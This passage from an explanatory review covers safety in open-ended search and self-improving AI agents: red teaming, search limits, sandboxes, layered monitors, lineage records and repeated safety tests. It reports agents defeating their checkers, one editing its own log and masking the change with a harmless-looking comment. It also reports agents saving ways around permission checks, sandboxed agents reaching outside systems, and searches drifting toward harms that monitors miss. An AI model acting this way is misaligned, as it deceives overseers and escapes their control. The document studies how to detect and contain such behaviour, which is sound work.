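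The same approach can test agents as well as chat models. Samvelyan describes MADRID, which looks for weaknesses in TiZero, a system that plays a football video game. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells. For each cell, it searches for situations with the ball there in which TiZero does much worse than a reference player would. Some of the failures it found involve the offside rule.

#### What full coverage cannot prove

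A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a search that finds no attack is much weaker evidence of safety, because a better search or a different judge might have found one. Even a full grid covers only the categories its designers chose. A model could fail in a way that fits none of the 154 combinations of risk and style, even when measured coverage is 100%.

Rainbow Teaming also keeps only the best prompt in each cell. If developers train the model to refuse that prompt, other attacks of the same kind may still work. The prompts in these experiments are short requests to a chat model, so we can learn little from them about how an agent will behave over hours of work with real tools.

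Rainbow Teaming also attacks a target that stays the same, whereas an open-ended system keeps changing. Sheth and colleagues accept that open-ended search can make other systems more robust, but they want red teams to test the whole process as it changes. That would take many more attacks. One Darwin Gödel Machine run produced a new agent in each of 80 rounds, so attacking every agent 2,000 times would take 160,000 attacks, and the results wouldn't cover any agent produced later.

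## Limiting what the search may explore

Red teaming finds a dangerous artifact only after a search has produced it and somebody has run it. Engineers can also limit the search. They can screen candidates before running them, decide which ones may reproduce, keep exploration close to safe behaviour, check each change, or run the whole search in a sandbox. All of these limits require knowing something about the danger in advance, and most can remove stepping stones along with harmful candidates.

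### Never running the dangerous candidate

Ecoffet and colleagues use the term "selective discovery" for finding good designs without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. For instance, someone evolving controllers for an expensive robot would never want to run one that breaks it. Ordinary evolutionary search can't guarantee this, because it identifies bad controllers by running them.

Researchers have proposed two benchmarks, which are standard problems for comparing methods. The simpler one asks novelty search to discover as many new behaviours as possible without evaluating a single robot that crashes into a wall. The other uses a MAP-Elites experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, which bred images for many categories at once. The search receives lists of wanted and unwanted categories, and must find excellent candidates for the wanted ones without ever producing a high-scoring candidate for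 an unwanted one. Researchers steer it by choosing which cells supply the parents.

Failure is harmless in both benchmarks because the crashes are simulated and the images don't hurt anyone. Researchers can therefore count the violations and compare methods that would be too risky to try on a real machine.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that a search might use the relationships in meaning between categories to prevent unwanted results. If images of rifles are unwanted, for example, the search could avoid breeding from images of other weapons. But the skull on Picbreeder descended from a crescent and a doughnut, so an image's meaning may be a poor guide to what its descendants will look like.

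The crash benchmark is also harder than it sounds. Novelty search's first maze robots earned their scores by running into walls, and banning crashes would remove those early steps. The search would have to start from a robot that already avoids walls and predict crashes without running the robot.

Suppose the search proposes 10,000 candidates, of which 1,000 would crash. A predictor that catches 99% of the bad ones still lets 10 through. For a 95% chance of no crashes, it could miss only about one bad candidate in 20,000, assuming its mistakes are independent. Engineers can make the predictor stricter, but it will then reject more harmless candidates. If it rejects 20% of the 9,000 harmless ones, the search loses 1,800 designs. The predictor is probably most likely to reject unfamiliar designs, because it has the least evidence about them.

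### A pass mark for reproduction

A minimal criterion needs no predictions, because it applies after the trial. Lehman and Stanley added one to novelty search in 2010, in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*. They argued that all successful organisms meet the same minimal criteria, survival and reproduction, and that evolution keeps discovering new ways to meet them. In their algorithm, only candidates that pass a test compete on novelty.

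This helps in a maze without outer walls, where robots can raise their novelty scores by wandering into empty space. A criterion of staying inside the maze excludes those robots from reproducing. A criterion of zero collisions would also exclude any robot that crashed, however high its novelty score.

The crash has still happened, and the offspring of careful robots can crash too. If 5% of mutated copies hit a wall, a search with 250,000 evaluations will include about 12,500 crashes, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a hospital corridor.

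In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) set minimal criteria for both robots and mazes, and a single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes through them. Sheth and colleagues suggest building safety constraints into such a system. For example, a maze might count as solved only if the robot never touched a wall, so mazes that no robot could cross without touching one would die out.

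Some of those mazes might have been stepping stones. A rule against stumbling, for example, would have ended the lineage of the POET agent that learned to walk upright among small stumps.

The designer also has to decide how strict to make the minimal criterion. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) tests the effect of this choice in Chromaria, a simulated world of coloured creatures. Each creature has to travel to a place where the ground's colours match its own and settle there. Every creature that succeeds gets to reproduce, however well it does compared with the others.

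Ten runs required a 95% colour match for a creature to reproduce, twenty required 87.5%, ten required 75%, and ten more let every creature reproduce. Each run lasted 350,000 reproductions and took five to seven days. The world stagnated when the criterion was extremely strict and when there was none, but it diversified in an orderly way at a suitable level in between. The runs without a criterion also dropped a rule against settling in the first 25 time steps, so the colour test wasn't the only difference between them and the other runs.

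The result suggests that a restriction can help invention as well as hinder it, although matching colours isn't a safety rule. Soros and colleagues also point out that many creatures may pass even a very strict criterion, so a high pass rate doesn't show that a safety rule leaves the search enough room to explore.

### Staying near safe behaviour

Sheth and colleagues propose confining exploration to a neighbourhood around behaviour already known to be safe. Suppose earlier robots ended safely at (1,1), (2,1), (1,2) and (6,5), and a new robot may end no more than 2 units from one of those points. The search may then visit (2,2) but not (6,1), which is 4 units from the nearest known safe point, although novelty search would score (6,1) much higher. It could reach (6,1) in two moves if a robot can first end safely at (4,1). If everything in between is dangerous, the search cannot reach (6,1),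 even though that point is harmless.

The program also can determine where a robot ends up only by running the robot. To prevent harm, it has to assess an untested design by its similarity to tested ones. One way to do this is to use statistical confidence bounds, which Sheth and colleagues mention as a technique for safe exploration.

Here is a simplified version for a walking robot with one adjustable setting. The robot's stability margin is above zero when it stays upright and below zero when it falls. Engineers know that the setting 1.00 is safe, and they assume that the margin changes by at most 2 for each unit of the setting. The program then works as follows:

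1. Test a setting within the safe range and measure the margin.
2. Subtract the largest likely measurement error, here 0.2, to get a cautious lower bound.
3. Divide the lower bound by 2. Any setting within that distance of the tested one must also have a margin of at least zero, so add it to the safe range.
4. Test the edge of the new range, and repeat until the range stops growing.

| Setting tested | Measured margin | Lower bound | Safe range now extends up to |
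|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.40 |
| 1.40 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| 1.65 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.75 |
| 1.75 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.75 |

The search stops at 1.75. Suppose the robot falls at every setting from 1.9 to 2.6, but 3.0 gives the fastest walk. This method will never find that walk, because tests below the gap provide no guarantee about settings above it. Novelty search could cross the gap, because it doesn't penalise falling.

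More realistic versions use a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the tested designs. The program for the six-legged robot that learned to limp gave some preference to uncertain gaits because they might be fast, but a program designed for safety has to avoid them, since they might also be dangerous.

The guarantee also holds only if the engineers are right about how quickly the margin can change. If the margin could actually change by 4 per unit, the first test would justify going only as far as 1.20, and the robot might fall at 1.40. For program code, there may be no useful figure for this rate, because changing one character can make a command delete a different folder.

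Shielding checks an agent's actions instead of its design. A separate program inspects each action before the agent carries it out and blocks or replaces dangerous ones, for instance by braking when a wall is too close. The designer needs to know which actions lead to harm, which is fairly easy for a slow robot in a maze and much harder for an agent with access to someone's computer.

A shield that brakes a robot before it hits a wall could preserve stepping stones that a ban on crashing would remove, because robots that head for walls could still become parents. But the search might then breed robots that rely on the brake and would crash without it. Engineers would have to either keep the shield on the finished robot or treat every use of the brake as a failed trial, and the second option would remove the stepping stones again.

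### Checking each change

Sheth and colleagues also propose budgets that cap how much complexity or novelty may increase from one artifact to the next, so that people can keep up. With a limit of 100 lines per step, the 9,663 lines of code behind the best group-evolved agent would have taken at least 97 steps, and reviewers could have inspected each step.

Capping the size of each change slows the search but doesn't limit how far it can eventually go. To limit that, engineers would also need to cap the total difference from the last version that a person reviewed. They would need a better measure of change than the number of lines changed. Agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment defeated its checker after only two changes in its lineage.

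Small budgets also rule out improvements that need several changes at once. If a language model has to spread related edits over several steps to stay within the budget, the half-finished program may not run, and the search may discard it before the model makes the next edit.

Another option is to write rules that no artifact may break, such as "never turn off logging", and have a language model judge compliance. Rules can cover harms that are hard to express as a number. Sheth and colleagues cite work suggesting that language models can judge compliance well if they reason for long enough first. But somebody still has to foresee the kind of harm, and the judge can make mistakes.

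Something outside the agent also has to enforce the rules, since agent 114 defeated its checker by breaking an explicit instruction. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a design in which one part of the system can evaluate and halt the rest, and agents can't modify that part.

Even a small rate of false alarms adds up over a long lineage. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of harmless changes, a lineage of 20 harmless changes has only a 36% chance of passing without a rejection. The search may find another route, but that will take longer.

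#### Selection by people

People can do more than approve or reject the final result. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that they could choose which candidates reproduce, alter the incentives during a run, stop an agent that is about to cause harm, or breed the finished artifacts further. In a 2014 experiment, Woolley and Stanley found that combining human choices with novelty search made the search more efficient. Ecoffet and colleagues want similar experiments to test whether human choices also make the products safer.

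A person can recognise harm without defining it in advance, but has to look at each result, which takes time. A full run of the automatic search for the skull covered 4.5 million images. Looking at each one for two seconds would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

Ecoffet and colleagues therefore want to know which human judgements have the most influence, and whether a model trained on a sample of those judgements could guide the rest of the search. Such a model is most reliable for artifacts like the ones people have rated, but an open-ended search keeps moving away from those. The model might also discard stepping stones by applying the same criteria throughout.

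They also propose training a controller that receives an exact statement of the goal and sets the incentives for the search. If this worked, it would show that people can steer such a search towards a chosen outcome, but they would still have to state the goal correctly, including every harm they want to avoid.

### Isolating the search

Isolation works even if nobody knows which artifacts are dangerous, but engineers need to identify and close every route by which an artifact could affect the outside world.

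The Darwin Gödel Machine's sandboxes had time limits and kept agents from modifying the host computer. Its archive also let Zhang and colleagues return to an earlier version. They did not use the evolved agents in real software development. They ran the hyperagents in containers with a restricted workspace, but could not block every network connection because the agents depended on commercial language models.

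An agent in a sandbox can't practise on live websites or with real users, so the search can't discover skills that depend on them. Time limits remove slow programs along with those that would never stop. Isolation contains an artifact only until somebody takes it out. This gives people time to test the artifact but doesn't show whether it is safe.

A sandbox may also have a way out that nobody has noticed. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents being tested had reached real outside systems from environments the companies thought were isolated. Those agents did not come from open-ended search, but an evolved agent could use the same kind of gap.

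### Can safety, speed and novelty all be high?

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the general problem with two imaginary societies. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that make weapons easier to build. In the other, a central agency controls what scientists work on and what they may tell each other, which probably slows progress badly. Ecoffet and colleagues don't settle how to design a system with most of the benefits and little of the risk.

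Sheth and colleagues describe an "impossible triangle" of safety, speed and novelty. Safety is how well a system keeps to its constraints and avoids harm, speed is how fast it produces artifacts, and novelty is how original those artifacts are. They write that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse.

They assert this without proving it. Their example is OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, while its registry of add-on skills grew to over 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. Without a slower-growing registry for comparison, these figures don't show that speed caused the flaws, or that fixing them would have made the skills less original.

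Limiting a search does not always reduce the variety of what it finds, and a badly tuned system can often improve in several ways at once. Enhanced POET's stricter transfer rule made the search faster without reducing the variety of its courses, and nothing suggests that it made the search less safe. In Chromaria, a suitable restriction increased diversity.

A weaker version of the claim, that no single design is best for speed, safety and novelty, is plausible when checking is slow. Suppose that reviewers can examine 100 artifacts a day and the search produces 1,000. They can sacrifice speed by slowing the search down, safety by letting 900 artifacts a day through unchecked, or novelty by keeping the artifacts so similar that one check covers ten of them.

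The conflict largely disappears when checking is easy, as with formal proofs, or unnecessary, as when a search builds programs from commands that can't do the harm in question. The conflict therefore seems to come from how hard it is to check a given kind of artifact for a given harm, rather than from open-ended search itself.

Researchers could test this with the crash benchmark. They would run novelty search without any limit, then with a minimal criterion, a crash predictor and a shield, each at several levels of strictness. Every version would get the same computing time and perhaps 20 runs with different random seeds. For each one, they would record:

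- **Speed:** how many candidates it evaluates per hour.
- **Novelty:** how many different places its robots reach without crashing.
- **Safety:** how many robots crash per 1,000 trials.

The novelty count has to exclude crashes, because otherwise a ban on crashing would reduce novelty by definition. The strong claim would be false if one version reliably beat another on two measures without doing worse on the third. The weaker claim would be false if one version scored best on all three. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with an artificial delay before each safety check. If the conflict grew with the delay, that would support the explanation that it comes from the time checking takes.

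They could also record how often each version reached the maze's exit, to find out whether its limit had removed necessary stepping stones. But a maze soon runs out of new behaviour. To see whether the conflict gets worse as a search continues, they would need a world like POET's, which keeps producing new problems.

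## Monitoring a search while it runs

Limits set in advance cover only foreseen dangers, so people also need to watch a search as it runs and be ready to stop it or undo its changes. Monitoring methods differ in what they track and in how thoroughly they have been tested.

| What people watch | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| single artifacts | a cheap monitor that passes suspicious cases upwards | a proposal |
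| lineages | a record of every parent, change and score | in use with the Darwin Gödel Machine |
| the whole population | activity statistics | tried on artificial worlds and fossils, to measure innovation |
| successive versions | the same safety tests after each update | several experiments in 2026 |
| new kinds of artifact | monitors that learn alongside the search | a proposal |

### Single artifacts

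People can't examine everything a search produces, so Sheth and colleagues propose layered oversight. A monitor that takes little compute, such as a small language model, screens every artifact and passes suspicious ones to a person or to a more capable monitor that needs more compute.

Suppose a search produces 100,000 artifacts a day, of which 10 are harmful. The low-compute monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 2% of the others. Each day it flags 9 harmful artifacts and about 2,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 200 flags is correct. Most flags are wrong despite the low false alarm rate because harmless artifacts outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one.

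A person would need about 335 hours to review one day's flags at ten minutes each. A second monitor can reduce this work. The table assumes that the second monitor also catches 90% of harmful artifacts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's.

| Set-up | Flags that reach a person | Harmful artifacts among them | Harmful artifacts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
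| Cheap monitor only | 2,009 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Cheap monitor, then costly one | 48 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Cheap monitor tuned to catch 99%, with 10% false alarms, then costly one | 209 | 8.9 | 1.1 |

The second monitor cuts the review to about eight hours. It can't recover anything the first one missed, so it makes sense to let the first raise many false alarms, as long as the second can handle about 10,000 cases a day. The benefit shrinks if both monitors tend to misjudge the same artifacts.

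In an evolutionary search, a flagged artifact may also have offspring before anyone reviews it. The program could bar flagged artifacts from becoming parents until they are reviewed, but this would hold back about 2,000 harmless ones a day, some of which could be stepping stones.

Sheth and colleagues also suggest that systems explain their decisions in plain language so that overseers can check the reasoning. An explanation helps only if it is accurate. The change that let agent 114 defeat the Darwin Gödel Machine's checker came with a harmless-looking comment, which would have misled a monitor that relied on comments.

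The Darwin Gödel Machine already tests its agents' coding in layers, giving extra tests to the highest scorers. A safety monitor would instead give extra tests to the agents that look most suspicious. Sheth and colleagues present layered oversight as a research direction and report no trial of it.

### Lineages

When a monitor finds a harmful artifact, engineers can use a lineage record to look up which other artifacts share the fault. Zhang and colleagues kept such a record for the Darwin Gödel Machine. It includes every code change, along with the prompts, settings and test results, and forms a tree with the starting agent at its root.

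Engineers could use such a tree to trace a fault as follows:

1. List the faulty agent's ancestors, back to one known to be sound.
2. Test the ancestor halfway along. If it has the fault, the fault appeared at or before that point; otherwise it appeared later.
3. Repeat with the remaining half until a single change separates a sound parent from a faulty child.
4. Find all of that child's descendants, then withdraw or retest them.

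For a lineage of 20 changes, this takes at most five rounds of testing. It finds the step at which the behaviour appeared, even if an earlier change also contributed to it. It can fail if the behaviour comes and goes along the lineage, or is so rare that a test of one ancestor may miss it.

The agents must not be able to edit the record of the search. Agent 114 altered its own log of tool use, but it couldn't edit the program that maintained the archive, so people could still read the code change there.

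Withdrawing a whole branch can discard useful work. Agent 24 introduced the simple text-replacement tool that many later agents built on. If that change had contained a security flaw, removing every descendant would have thrown away much of the run's progress, so engineers might have preferred to repair and retest each agent. Dealing with such a flaw is harder still in Group-Evolving Agents, where changes also pass between branches.

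The scores in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive don't cover refusals of harmful requests, so anyone who wanted to know when refusals weakened would have to test the saved agents.

Programs could undo their own changes long before language models existed. Ren and colleagues describe Jürgen Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm from the 1990s, which backtracks through a program's changes to itself and removes those that didn't lead to a lasting rise in the rate of reward. Because the algorithm selects changes by reward, it would keep one that raised reward by gaming the evaluator.

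### The whole population

Some changes show up only when people look at all the artifacts together. Evolutionary activity statistics, which Bedau devised with Norman Packard and proposed in 1992, track how long the components of an evolving system persist and how widely they spread. A component can be a species, a gene or, in a search for agents, a tool. The idea is that a component that keeps spreading is probably useful to whatever carries it.

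A component can also spread by luck. To correct for this, researchers run a neutral shadow, a copy of the system in which success is random. In *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Standish applied the method to Ecolab, a simulated ecology. His shadow population goes through the same rises and falls as the real one, but the program assigns them to species at random.

Let nᵢ(s) be the number of copies of component *i* at time *s*, and mᵢ(s) the number in the shadow. The component's activity is its total excess over the shadow so far:

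aᵢ(t) = the sum, over all times s up to t, of max(0, nᵢ(s) − mᵢ(s))

Three statistics then describe the whole system:

- **Diversity**, D, is the number of components present.
- **Mean cumulative activity** is the sum of all their activities divided by D.
- **New activity** is the number of components whose activity has just passed a set threshold, divided by D.

Suppose a population has three components and the threshold is 50.

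| Component | Excess over shadow in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Activity after round 2 | Activity after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +20, +10, −45 | 30 | 30 |
| B | +10, +30, +40 | 40 | 80 |
| C | −30, −40, +5 | 0 | 5 |

Mean cumulative activity rises from 23.3 to 38.3 in round 3. Component B passes the threshold in that round, so new activity is 1/3. Standish also used a threshold of 50 in Ecolab, because values below 50 were about as common in the shadow population as in the real one.

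*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) used cumulative activity to compare artificial worlds with life on Earth. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) then sorted systems into three classes, with absent, bounded or unbounded adaptive activity. According to Standish, Bedau later added a class for systems in which old components keep accumulating activity but nothing new succeeds.

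| Class | Diversity | Mean cumulative activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero |
| Uncreative | bounded | unbounded | none |
| Creative but bounded | bounded | bounded | positive |
| Creative and unbounded | unbounded | positive | positive |

In Ecolab, the class depended on the mutation rate. With very little mutation, the ecology settled down and its surviving species accumulated activity indefinitely. With a lot of mutation, new species replaced one another too quickly for any to build up activity. The statistics therefore distinguish a search whose inventions persist from one that only produces many new things.

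#### What a sudden change can reveal

A jump in new activity shows that something has begun to spread and where to look for it. This can be informative when simpler counts are reassuring. In the earlier example of 1,000 ordinary and 10 evasive programs, the total fell to 25 in three rounds, which looked like success. A neutral shadow would have deleted both kinds at the same rate, so the evasive programs' excess over the shadow would have grown every round. But it would not have passed a threshold of 50 until round four, when they already made up about 93% of the population.

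The alarm doesn't show whether the spreading component is harmful, since Tierra's parasites and a better file-editing tool could produce the same curve. A sudden fall in diversity is just as ambiguous, because one variant might be taking over by solving the problem or by exploiting the evaluator.

Changes in diversity can also come from outside the search. *Diversity Evolution* describes how the diversity of marine animals levelled off in the Palaeozoic era and has grown faster and faster since the end of the Permian period. Standish estimates that breaking one supercontinent into six equal continents could by itself multiply diversity by about 3.5, because each continent would evolve its own species. Dividing a search into six separate populations might cause a similar rise without making any artifact more inventive or more dangerous.

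These statistics are weakest where a single artifact could do serious harm. A dangerous agent that exists as one copy won't pass a threshold of 50 for a long time, if ever. People also have to choose what to count, and a monitor that tracks only tools will miss a harmful habit in the agents' written instructions. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) adds that the measures don't distinguish components built up step by step from those made by recombining existing ones. An engineer would need that information to trace a harmful component to its source.

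The statistics have limits even as measures of innovation. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built toy models that eventually achieved unbounded activity, but he found the results so underwhelming that he concluded open-endedness must involve something more. Bedau and colleagues designed the statistics to classify evolution, and this work does not test whether they can warn of danger.

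### The Evolutionary Safety framework

A population can look stable while its members gradually become less safe. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) set out a framework for detecting this in systems that repeatedly improve themselves. They ask whether safety properties survive, weaken or recover as a system builds on its own earlier changes.

The framework's example compares two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record of it. The other saves it as a skill, gets a high score and uses it again, and a later model may learn it from that agent's work. The framework covers only the second case, because there the failure affects later versions.

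Gong and colleagues list six forms the risk can take: shifting priorities, accumulating errors, contaminated memories, weakening safeguards, a biased or changing evaluator, and faults inherited by successors. These forms can overlap. Their taxonomy sorts risks by the part of the system that carries or spreads a change.

| Domain | What can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent agent state | memories, skills, tools | an agent saves a way around a permission check |
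| Model state | trained parameters | further training weakens a model's refusals |
| Evaluation and feedback | tests, judges, practice tasks | a judge rewards finished tasks and overlooks broken permissions |
| Computational substrate | hardware and the conditions in which code runs | an automated chip repair passes its simulation but weakens access control |
| Meta-level updates and co-evolution | the update procedure, or other systems that adapt in response | an agent changes the rule for saving skills so that it skips security checks |

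The last domain deserves the closest monitoring because an unsafe rule for saving skills can affect every later update, whereas an unsafe skill affects the tasks that use it.

#### How the framework measures safety

The framework measures safety at four levels. A state is one version of the system, and an update is the step from one version to the next. A trajectory is a series of updates, and a lineage includes everything derived from a version, such as models trained on its output.

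To measure an update, people test both versions with the same evaluator in the same environment and subtract:

change in risk = risk of the new version − risk of the old version

Suppose the old version fails 2 of 200 safety tests and the new one fails 7. The measured failure rate has risen by 2.5 percentage points, though a difference this small could easily be chance. Repeating the comparison after every update makes a false alarm more likely. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 80 harmless updates will produce about four.

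Comparing each version only with its parent can miss a gradual rise in failures. If the failure rate rises by half a percentage point per update, no single comparison is likely to show it, but after 20 updates the rate will be 10 points higher. Engineers should therefore also compare each version with the first one. For whole trajectories, Gong and colleagues suggest recording the highest risk reached, how long unsafe behaviour lasted and how long recovery took.

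They also propose a way to tell whether a search generates risky candidates or selects them. It compares the average risk of the selected candidates with the average risk of all the candidates proposed:

selection shift = Σ p(k) r(k) − Σ q(k) r(k)

Here r(k) is the risk of candidate *k*, q(k) is its share of the proposals, and p(k) is its share after selection. In their example, two equally likely candidates take harmful actions 10% and 30% of the time, so the average risk is 20%. A rule that always picks the second candidate raises that average by 10 percentage points. To calculate this change, engineers have to keep and test the rejected candidates too.

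To find the cause of a change, Gong and colleagues recommend running two copies of the system from the same starting point and switching off one kind of update, such as writing to memory, in one of them. They also describe a test for lasting damage, in which researchers give the system a bad input, let it adapt, remove the input, and check whether the unsafe behaviour remains.

Gong and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so their framework is a plan for collecting evidence. It may be most useful for separating claims that are easy to confuse. For example, a record of an agent's ancestry can show that it could have inherited a fault, but only testing the agent can show that it did.

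### Repeating the safety tests

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) reported that no benchmark yet tracked safety over a long period of self-improvement. The longer people wait between tests, the longer a change can go unnoticed. In one reported case, an OpenClaw agent's new instructions went unnoticed for two weeks.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* retested household agents, built on seven models, every 20 steps as they learned from harmless tasks. Harmful requests succeeded more often soon after learning began. The rate then levelled off, and no agent became as safe as it had been originally. In longer runs of more than 800 steps, safety declined further. Someone who waited several hundred steps before testing would have found the damage long after most of it had happened.

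The same experiments help explain the decline. Saved experience makes an agent's input longer, which could itself affect behaviour, so the researchers also tested agents with equally long inputs that contained no experience. The table shows how often harmful requests to agents using a web browser succeeded.

| Model | Before learning | With saved experience | Longer input, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
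| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

The content of the memories was therefore responsible. Most described how to carry out a task, which seems to have encouraged agents to act when they should have refused. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made agents refuse harmless requests, so a monitor should count both kinds of mistake.

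*SEABench* (2026) compares agents that had modified themselves with copies that hadn't. The modified agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the unmodified ones failed none. This probably exaggerates the effect of self-modification. The unmodified agents failed 833 (24%) of all 3,435 candidate tests, so the 720 must have been unusually favourable to them. The modified agents failed 1,105 (32%) of the 3,435. Self-modification made these agents less safe on average but corrected some of their faults. They failed 514 tests that the unmodified agents passed, and passed 242 that the unmodified agents failed.

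An average can also hide severe losses of ability in individual lineages. In the experiments in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), these losses were concentrated in a few lineages, even where average performance improved. The checks for accepting updates agreed with later results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time. Accepting fewer updates reduced visible setbacks but didn't make the checks more accurate.

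#### Detecting a fault is not enough

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked safety in every generation and studied what happens after a test finds a fault. Language models repeatedly edited programs that had to check permissions before acting. Each run started from a correct program, called the founder.

Checking for permission before every action is slow. In one case, an edit made the program save the result of the check and repeat it only when a version number changed. The edited program passed every test. The researchers then changed the rules so that someone else could withdraw permission without changing that number. The original program still behaved correctly because it checked every time, but the edited program carried on without permission.

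They tested this problem in 48 runs that used parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve. After the rules changed, some runs kept ranking programs by their old scores. In others, the researchers retested the archive and updated the scores. The table shows the selected programs after 60 rounds of editing.

| Scores used | Unsafe (of 48) | Fully correct (of 48) | Unsafe on separate tests (of 48) |
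|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 | 7 | 25 |
| Refreshed scores | 0 | 48 | 3 |

Every archive behind the 22 unsafe choices also contained a correct program, but it ranked lower on the old scores. People can therefore misread a lineage record if they treat an old pass as still valid. Reverting to an earlier version carries the same risk, because some versions that had passed the original tests failed under the new rules.

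In a related experiment with 72 runs, Zhang, Wang and colleagues varied which programs had to pass the new tests. Checking only the parents used for further editing left 22 unsafe programs running at the end. When they checked only the programs chosen to run, none of those was unsafe on the main tests, although some parents were. This suggests that an open-ended search can safely keep an unsafe artifact in its archive as a stepping stone, as long as nobody puts it to use.

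Rejecting every new candidate doesn't solve the problem if the current program is also faulty. A rule that kept the current program whenever no candidate passed left the unsafe program running. Returning to the founder restored safety in all 14 such cases. If no saved version passes, the only safe choice is to pause.

Repair also worked better when the language model edited the founder instead of the faulty code. Of 42 faulty programs, 14 were still unsafe after six generations of editing the faulty code, compared with 1 when the model edited the founder. The advantage varied between language models.

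These controls didn't prevent useful progress. The cost of running the programs in the main study fell by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of the tests. But the tasks had clear rules, reliable tests and a correct program to return to. An open-ended search for new kinds of agent may have none of these. The three failures on separate tests also show that even a well-tested program can have an undetected fault.

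### Monitors that learn with the search

A fixed monitor becomes less useful as a search moves away from the artifacts it was built for. If it catches 90% of familiar harms but only 30% of new ones, its overall detection rate falls to 60% once half the harmful artifacts are new. Rainbow Teaming similarly found many more successful attacks when it ran a fresh search on a retrained model than the model's results on the old attacks had suggested.

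Using the monitor to choose parents also favours harmful artifacts that the monitor misses. Suppose that it catches 90% of artifacts whose harm is obvious but only 10% of those whose harm is hidden, and that 1 harmful artifact in 100 is hidden. In each round, every artifact makes one copy of the same type, and the program deletes whatever the monitor flags. The ratio of hidden to obvious harm then rises ninefold every round. After three rounds, 88% of the harmful artifacts are hidden, and the monitor's detection rate has fallen from 89% to about 20%. Engineers would see fewer flags and might conclude that the search had become safer.

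No artifact has to understand the monitor for this to happen, any more than Ofria's organisms in Avida had to understand his test.

One precaution is a second set of tests that never influences the search. Gong and colleagues recommend separating the evaluator that selects updates from the one that measures safety. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used one set of tests to select programs and a hidden set to measure the results. If failures fall on the first set but not on the hidden set, the search is probably learning to pass the particular tests used to monitor it. The hidden tests must stay out of selection at every level, including an engineer's decisions about when to restart the search. Restarting until the search passes the hidden tests also selects for passing them, though more slowly.

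Sheth and colleagues suggest that monitors should evolve alongside the search, learning to recognise new kinds of artifact and adjusting how cautious they are. Such monitors might themselves be open-ended. An evolving monitor could keep up with the search, but it could also start an arms race like the one in hide-and-seek. Gong and colleagues warn that systems adapting to each other may become too specialised, so a monitor that adapts to the latest tricks might stop recognising old ones. A monitor trained on artifacts it had already approved could also reinforce its own blind spots.

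Updating the monitor during a search makes it harder to tell whether the search has changed. If the share of flagged artifacts rises from 2% to 3% after an update, either the artifacts have become worse or the monitor has become stricter. Gong and colleagues recommend running the new monitor on saved artifacts. If it flags 3% of them and the old monitor flagged 2% of the same set, the monitor accounts for the rise.

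Sheth and colleagues don't test co-evolving monitors, but researchers could do so in a simulator where they already know the harmful behaviours. They would run the same search with three monitors: one that stays fixed, one that trains only on recent artifacts, and one that trains on both recent and old artifacts. They would then use hidden tests to count the harmful artifacts each monitor missed. Repeating the three runs without using the monitor's verdicts in selection would show how many of the misses came from novelty and how many from the search adapting to the monitor.
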